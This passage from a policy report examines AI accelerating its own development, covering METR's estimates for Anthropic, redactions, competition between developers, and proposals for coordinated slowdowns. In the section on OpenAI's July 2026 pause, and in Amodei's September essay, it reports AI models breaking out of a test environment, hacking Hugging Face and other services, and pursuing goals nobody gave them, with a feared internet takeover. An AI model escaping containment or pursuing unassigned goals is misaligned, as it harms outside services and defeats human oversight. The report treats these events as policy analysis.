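| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Without the latest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper slope (dprkay) | 1.63 times after the jump |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's lowest and highest alternatives | 1.1 and 2.9 times |

All these figures are based on well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's warning that messier work may not have improved as fast. Anthropic has found that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much weaker at choosing goals, a weakness that an index of gradable tasks would mostly miss.

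OpenAI's experience gives some reason for caution. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with the research tasks that OpenAI's models complete in practice. Between June and October 2026, the length of task the models could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so the result doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate. METR also says the error may go the other way, because growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

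The mix of benchmarks affects Claude models' scores more than their measured rate of improvement. Epoch AI found that the models do better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their overall scores would predict, so an index with more coding in it would rate them higher. But their advantage in software has been fairly constant from one generation to the next, so giving it more weight would raise every score without making the slope much steeper. A more serious problem is that the newest models are starting to get nearly everything right on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

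### The evidence Anthropic removed

In exchange for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact any information not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and describe the missing material in general terms. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts.

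Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what drove the acceleration risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

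The safety argument is reasonable for something like a training method that doubled Anthropic's pace, which would be useful to any competitor. It applies less obviously to a single figure such as the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, which would reveal that progress is possible but not how to achieve it. That figure is also among the most valuable to outsiders, since much of the uncertainty in models of the feedback loop comes from not knowing it.

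Even complete publication would not have settled everything, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, which gives readers some reason to wonder whether it held back.

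### How Anthropic's own estimates changed

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026), a review published that May, agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. The report relied heavily on a staff survey with a small sample, and its summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument did not account for a large acceleration before AI had fully automated research. METR later estimated that such an acceleration had occurred.

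In April, when Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend, Anthropic said AI was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress and attributed the jump to advances made by people. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company interviewed the researchers involved, who confirmed they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. If the account is right, some of the progress METR later measured came from people who had little help from AI.

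By August the company was less sure. In its public risk report, which covered events up to 15 July, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible.

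METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was therefore technically defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

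The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because of how Anthropic defines that threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. According to Cotra's summary, the policy has set two conditions since July 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if it is plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or another input.

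This rule measures progress against the fastest sustained rate before AI's help, while METR used the average rate over 19 months. The fastest sustained rate may have been higher than that average, which would make the ratio lower. But the rule also allows Anthropic to act on what it expects, so a company whose progress is at 1.9 times the old rate and still accelerating would meet the threshold before it observed a doubling.

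That autumn, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, then at 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. In early November, the company warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment, published the same week, to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it.

In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The company accepted the consequences of a doubling without conceding that AI had already caused one. The published measurements have an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show that the company was wrong.

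### What outsiders had expected

Most outside estimates were lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Mythos, put the speedup at 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 or 1.2 times for overall progress, because engineering is one part of research and research is one part of progress. Zvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. If METR's central guesses are right, that speedup had reached about 1.7 times by October.

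Earlier still, Redwood Research had forecast that AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering by early 2027. Doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain in engineering speed, and Anthropic appears to have achieved it sooner. In November 2025, the LessWrong user wunan flatly disbelieved the median twofold gain reported by heavy AI users at Anthropic, citing METR's trial in which developers overestimated how much AI helped them. Self-reports deserve that suspicion, but people who discounted them heavily seem to have missed a real trend.

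METR's findings led some people to expect a much greater acceleration. Cotra calculates that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's index of automation that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The published scores do not yet show compounding. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's progress since the break as roughly a straight line, though its slope of 29 points a year is fast. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen further, but it could not publish most of its data. The next year of scores should help to distinguish between the explanations. If AI's help is compounding, the line should bend upwards as Anthropic uses more capable models in its research. If Anthropic mainly gained from adopting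 reasoning models late, the line should stay straight, as OpenAI's did after 2024.

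## How scarcity and automation shape competition between developers

If a rival starts improving twice as fast, a developer can hire people who know how the rival did it or automate more of its own research. Both responses affect how far ahead the leaders stay and make it harder for any one company to slow down when its models look dangerous.

### Hiring people from rivals

Companies bid so much for a few researchers partly because those researchers remember the results of past experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading developer has tested 20 changes at large scale. Each test cost $10 million and took a month, and the developer had enough chips to run four at a time, so finding the three changes that worked took five months and cost $200 million. A rival that hires someone who knows which three worked can repeat them in one month for $30 million.

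A researcher who joins a competitor can bring useful knowledge without taking any documents. Trade-secret law protects a company's code and data, but the researcher will still remember which ideas were dead ends. California, where most of the American developers have their headquarters, also refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements.

Meta made the most expensive attempt to take the lead in AI by hiring. In June 2025 it paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI work. Its new superintelligence lab then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In September 2026, Wang still wrote that Meta was getting "closer to the frontier", according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. So fifteen months of hiring had not given Meta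 the lead, though it might have been further behind without the new staff.

Buying a start-up for its staff is faster than recruiting people one by one. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. OpenAI had planned to buy the whole company for about $3 billion, but that deal had just lapsed. Google gained a working team within days and kept it away from a competitor. Google's models were among the strongest by late 2026, but it already had thousands of researchers, so nobody can say how much the Windsurf team contributed.

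Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, announced her move to the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi in November 2025. A month later Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, which its technical report describes as a rival to DeepSeek's newest model at half the size. Her arrival alone can't explain why DeepSeek's lead seemed to disappear within weeks, because Xiaomi had released its own models earlier that year and DeepSeek publishes many of its methods.

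Hiring from a competitor seems better suited to catching up than to taking the lead, because a new employee knows only what the old employer had learned by the day they left. That knowledge also goes out of date faster as research speeds up. If the old employer's models now improve twice as fast, year-old knowledge of its methods is as outdated as two-year-old knowledge used to be. Agents may also change what departing employees can take with them. When agents run thousands of experiments, most of the results sit in logs that no one person has read, so employees are less able to remember them, though the logs make it easier to steal them all at once.

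### Whether automation widens or narrows leads

Automation could widen leads because the leader has better agents and more of them. A developer that has trained a new model can use it for research before anyone else, and a developer with more chips can run more copies. Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to models and large budgets for running them could add to each other. The lead can keep growing only if better agents produce noticeably faster research and the results stay secret.

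Leads could instead narrow if developers sell good agents to everyone soon after making them. A small company that could never recruit fifty experienced researchers might then rent agents to do equivalent work. This works only if the agents have the scarce skills and the company has enough chips to test their ideas.

The table compares how many effective researchers a developer with 1,000 researchers and one with 100 would have under different assumptions about agents. The numbers are illustrative.

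| What agents add | Large developer | Small developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| The work of 2,000 researchers at each company | 3,000 | 2,100 | 1.4 |
| Three times the output from each researcher | 3,000 | 300 | 10 |
| The work of 20,000 at the large developer and 2,000 at the small one, because the large one has ten times the chips | 21,000 | 2,100 | 10 |
| The same, but the large developer's private model is twice as useful | 41,000 | 2,100 | 20 |

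The gap closes only in the second row, where agents replace people and both companies can run the same number of them. If agents make each researcher more productive, the company with more researchers keeps its whole advantage. If the number of agents depends on chips, computing power becomes scarce instead of people. Anthropic expects something like this under full automation, when the pace of progress would depend entirely on computing power and how efficiently developers use it.

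Developers have very unequal amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, about 35 times what the Chinese developer MiniMax disclosed. A company that rents agents also pays the seller's price, while the seller pays only for the chips. By October 2026, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers were each running $23,000 worth of agents a day at customer prices. Matching this for 100 researchers over 250 working days would cost a rival $575 million.

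Developers also keep their best models to themselves for a while. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished three models that outsiders could not test. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was holding back new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's hostile commentary *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This may well prevent harm, but it can also leave the developer as the only company with access to the best research agents. On the experiments in TasteVal, the compute efficiency of the best models doubled about every three months. At that rate, a rival whose agents were three months older would need twice as much compute for the same result.

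Chinese developers are still close behind. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put the gap at about three months in December, comparing the best closed models available to the public with the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Neither comparison includes the models that developers keep private, so the true lag is probably longer. The measured lag will also shrink if American companies release less, even if Chinese models improve no faster.

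Lags in months can also mislead because, when every developer speeds up, the lag can halve while the difference in ability stays the same. At Anthropic's old pace of about 15 index points a year, a rival six months behind was about 7.5 points behind. At its recent pace of 29 points a year, a rival three months behind is 7.25 points behind.

Chinese models may stay close partly because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer that does this benefits from a competitor's research without hiring the researchers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an "industrial scale". Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an American official who considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called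 it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

The evidence does not yet show that automation has widened developers' leads. METR estimated that Anthropic had sped up 1.9 times, but the figure fell to 1.4 when the estimate included every developer's models. A widening lead could explain the drop, but there are other explanations. The conditions for wider leads clearly exist, since the richest developers have far more chips and use models that nobody else can. The conditions for narrower leads are weaker because, although almost anyone can buy agents, in 2026 they mostly still needed skilled people to direct them and so helped most where such people already worked.

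### Why slowing down alone is hard

The more a lead is worth, the harder it is for a developer to give it up for safety. The choice resembles a game in which two developers each decide whether to slow down. The table gives one developer's payoff in invented units.

| | Rival slows down | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Developer continues | 3 | 2 |

Both developers like a joint slowdown best. But a developer that slows down alone loses its position and gains little safety, because its rival keeps building the dangerous models. If p is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4p and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing down is better only if p is above two thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because neither side wants to cheat but each needs enough confidence that the other will slow down.

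That confidence is harder to get with more companies. If a developer has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

If continuing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, for instance because AI agents turn a small lead into a growing one, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by continuing whatever the rival does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. Confidence that the rival will slow down doesn't solve this, so the developers would need inspections and penalties that make cheating less attractive.

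Anthropic has said publicly that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also warns that the temptation to defect in secret is enormous, because a developer that continued while the others paused could take the lead. A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic argues that this would mainly change who leads, without giving governments and the public an agreed process for deciding how to use the extra time.

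Because researchers are scarce, they can demand safer practices from their employers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite such practices because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Researchers have this influence only while companies need them, so a threat to leave would matter much less if AI agents could replace most of them.

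Employees used this influence on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 people at frontier developers published a letter calling for tools that could slow automated AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei was among them. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that developers wanted neutral rules that would bind them all at once.

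### OpenAI's pause in July 2026

OpenAI had begun slowing part of its work a few days before the letter appeared. That month, its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

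OpenAI's pause was narrow. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. It also briefly shut down a software service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Forlini reports that the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs and product work continued. The new safeguards increased the compute needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%. OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra by early September, so the pause did not keep its strongest model off the market for long.

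OpenAI's published data show that training compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply in July, when the restrictions affected infrastructure that many teams shared. The August restrictions covered only Astra, and other models took up most of the compute they freed. The published percentages imply that those other models were already using about three times as much compute as Astra-class models, so total compute in the training that OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%.

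A rule that restricts one model may thus delay that model without slowing research much, because researchers can use the freed chips to test ideas for its successor. A company therefore gives up less by pausing and has less reason to fear pausing alone, but the world also gains less time than the word "pause" suggests. OpenAI concludes that discussions about pace should also cover what companies do with restricted compute. A rule could, for example, direct some of it to safety research.

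OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. But *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Pachocki also thought the best reason to train much smarter models quickly was to build defences against dangerous AI. A developer that accepts this argument always has a reason to continue, because each more capable model creates a need for a stronger defence.

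### The September call for a joint slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown that a swarm of agents could pursue goals nobody had given it, and he feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

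The plan allowed companies to keep training models. Its first step was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to study the models they already had.

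Other leaders agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman also backed the idea of pacing, while Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, approved of the direction but said the details needed work. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. None of them had yet accepted a limit on how fast they could go, so they gave up little by agreeing in public.

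Governments were much less willing. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times dismissed the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House later published an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommended measures similar to the outside evaluators, but its commitments are voluntary.

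The American lead over China may also be too short for Amodei's plan. He accepts that American companies can't slow down by more than their lead without letting Chinese projects overtake them. If that lead is six to twelve months, it can't provide the extra year or two he wants, so the plan works only if China joins or progresses more slowly. Amodei wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop people there from using data centres remotely, and act against distillation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, they would slow down somewhat anyway once American models improved more slowly. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially because catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it.

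### Doubts about the motives and the premise

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without waiting for the government. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), a sympathetic article in a conservative outlet, quotes his post at length. Sacks argued that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier, say their lead is growing, and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He saw no need for an antitrust exemption or for rules binding the competitors behind them. If the companies refused to slow down without such rules, he would take it as proof that they wanted regulation to protect their position.

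This argument depends on the size of the lead. A duopoly with a growing lead could slow down for a while without losing it, and two companies can reach an agreement much more easily than six. But if American developers are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, Google or another rival would soon overtake a duopoly that slowed down. Sacks also argued that China would "race ahead" if all development stopped, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. That makes it less clear how long the voluntary slowdown was supposed to last.

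Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the companies for nearly the opposite reason. Karpf wants regulation and agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the company that is winning the race set its pace. A slowdown that held every developer at its current position would greatly benefit the leader, and Anthropic was about to go public at the time.

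Anthropic has since moved the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. At its recent pace, Anthropic gains about 3 index points in six weeks, which is a lot when the leading developers are only months apart. But its researchers can keep testing ideas during the delay, so the final loss may be smaller, as it seems to have been at OpenAI.

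A Chinese lead may be less dangerous than Amodei assumes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks the grave danger of such a lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. It is unclear how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If Bauschard is right, American developers could tolerate the consequences of slowing down by more than their lead, and the game would look less like a prisoner's dilemma.

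Some members of Congress thought the plan asked for too little. Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal and civil liability for developers, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

### Proposed rules for automated research

The mildest proposal is to make companies report how far they have automated their research. OpenAI wants the law to require this of itself and its competitors. In a framework published in June 2026, Anthropic proposed a risk report at least every six months and outside testing that would cover automated research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that these rules would apply only to developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That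 would exempt most small competitors, which partly answers the charge that big companies want rules to keep others out.

Companies can easily write reports that flatter them. Zvi doubts that any requirements for a risk report could stop a determined company from gaming it, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping its own separate policy. The companies also measure automation so differently that their figures are hard to compare. Detailed reports might speed up the race, because a developer that learns how much a rival has gained from agents has a reason to copy that rival.

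Outside evaluators could check the reports. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. OpenAI has made the same commitment as Anthropic, but Zvi thinks neither has given evaluators the full access of an employee, since companies still want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's assessment of the company before publication, which shows how little the public may learn even when evaluators see a lot. Sacks disputes METR's independence, saying it has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A government agency could avoid that problem, but it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers.

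An actual slowdown needs stronger checks. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model is found to have dangerous capabilities. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire a single auditor whose findings bind all of them, or be legally required to pause. Private agreements might violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree on how much they will produce. A legal requirement would avoid this problem but take longer to introduce. Amodei therefore wants companies to begin with voluntary standards, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

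Verification is probably the hardest part of an agreement to pause. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use chips that also have ordinary purposes. Judging by OpenAI's data, an inspector could also confirm that a company had stopped training a particular model but miss that its chips were helping to design the next one. An agreement also has to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that pacing had to become predictable and verifiable.

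In November, Amodei proposed a waiting period that would be easier to check. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. If the cycle from one model to the next took 90 days and depended entirely on the newest model, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by 16% and a 90-day wait would double it. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

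The rule would matter most if cycles became very short. Toby Ord's argument about the feedback loop implies that a legal minimum on cycle length would prevent the most extreme kind of runaway growth, though not a large acceleration. Developers might avoid the rule by describing each new model as a minor update.

In September 2026, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. It would also halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans", according to the sponsors' statement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading developers support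 the bill, but it is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

Such a ban would have to define when AI is developing new AI "instead of humans". Claude already writes over 80% of Anthropic's code, so a ban on any substantial contribution by AI would outlaw the way developers work now. A ban only on research with no human involvement would be easy to evade, since a company could have one person approve every step without understanding it. Lawmakers would probably have to list the decisions people must make themselves, such as which experiments to run at large scale and when to begin training a new model, and check that those people had enough time and information to refuse.

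The ban would also bind only developers subject to American law at first. The bill would make it American policy to seek the same prohibition abroad through international agreements and export controls. Until other countries accepted it, American companies would have to stop while their foreign rivals continued.
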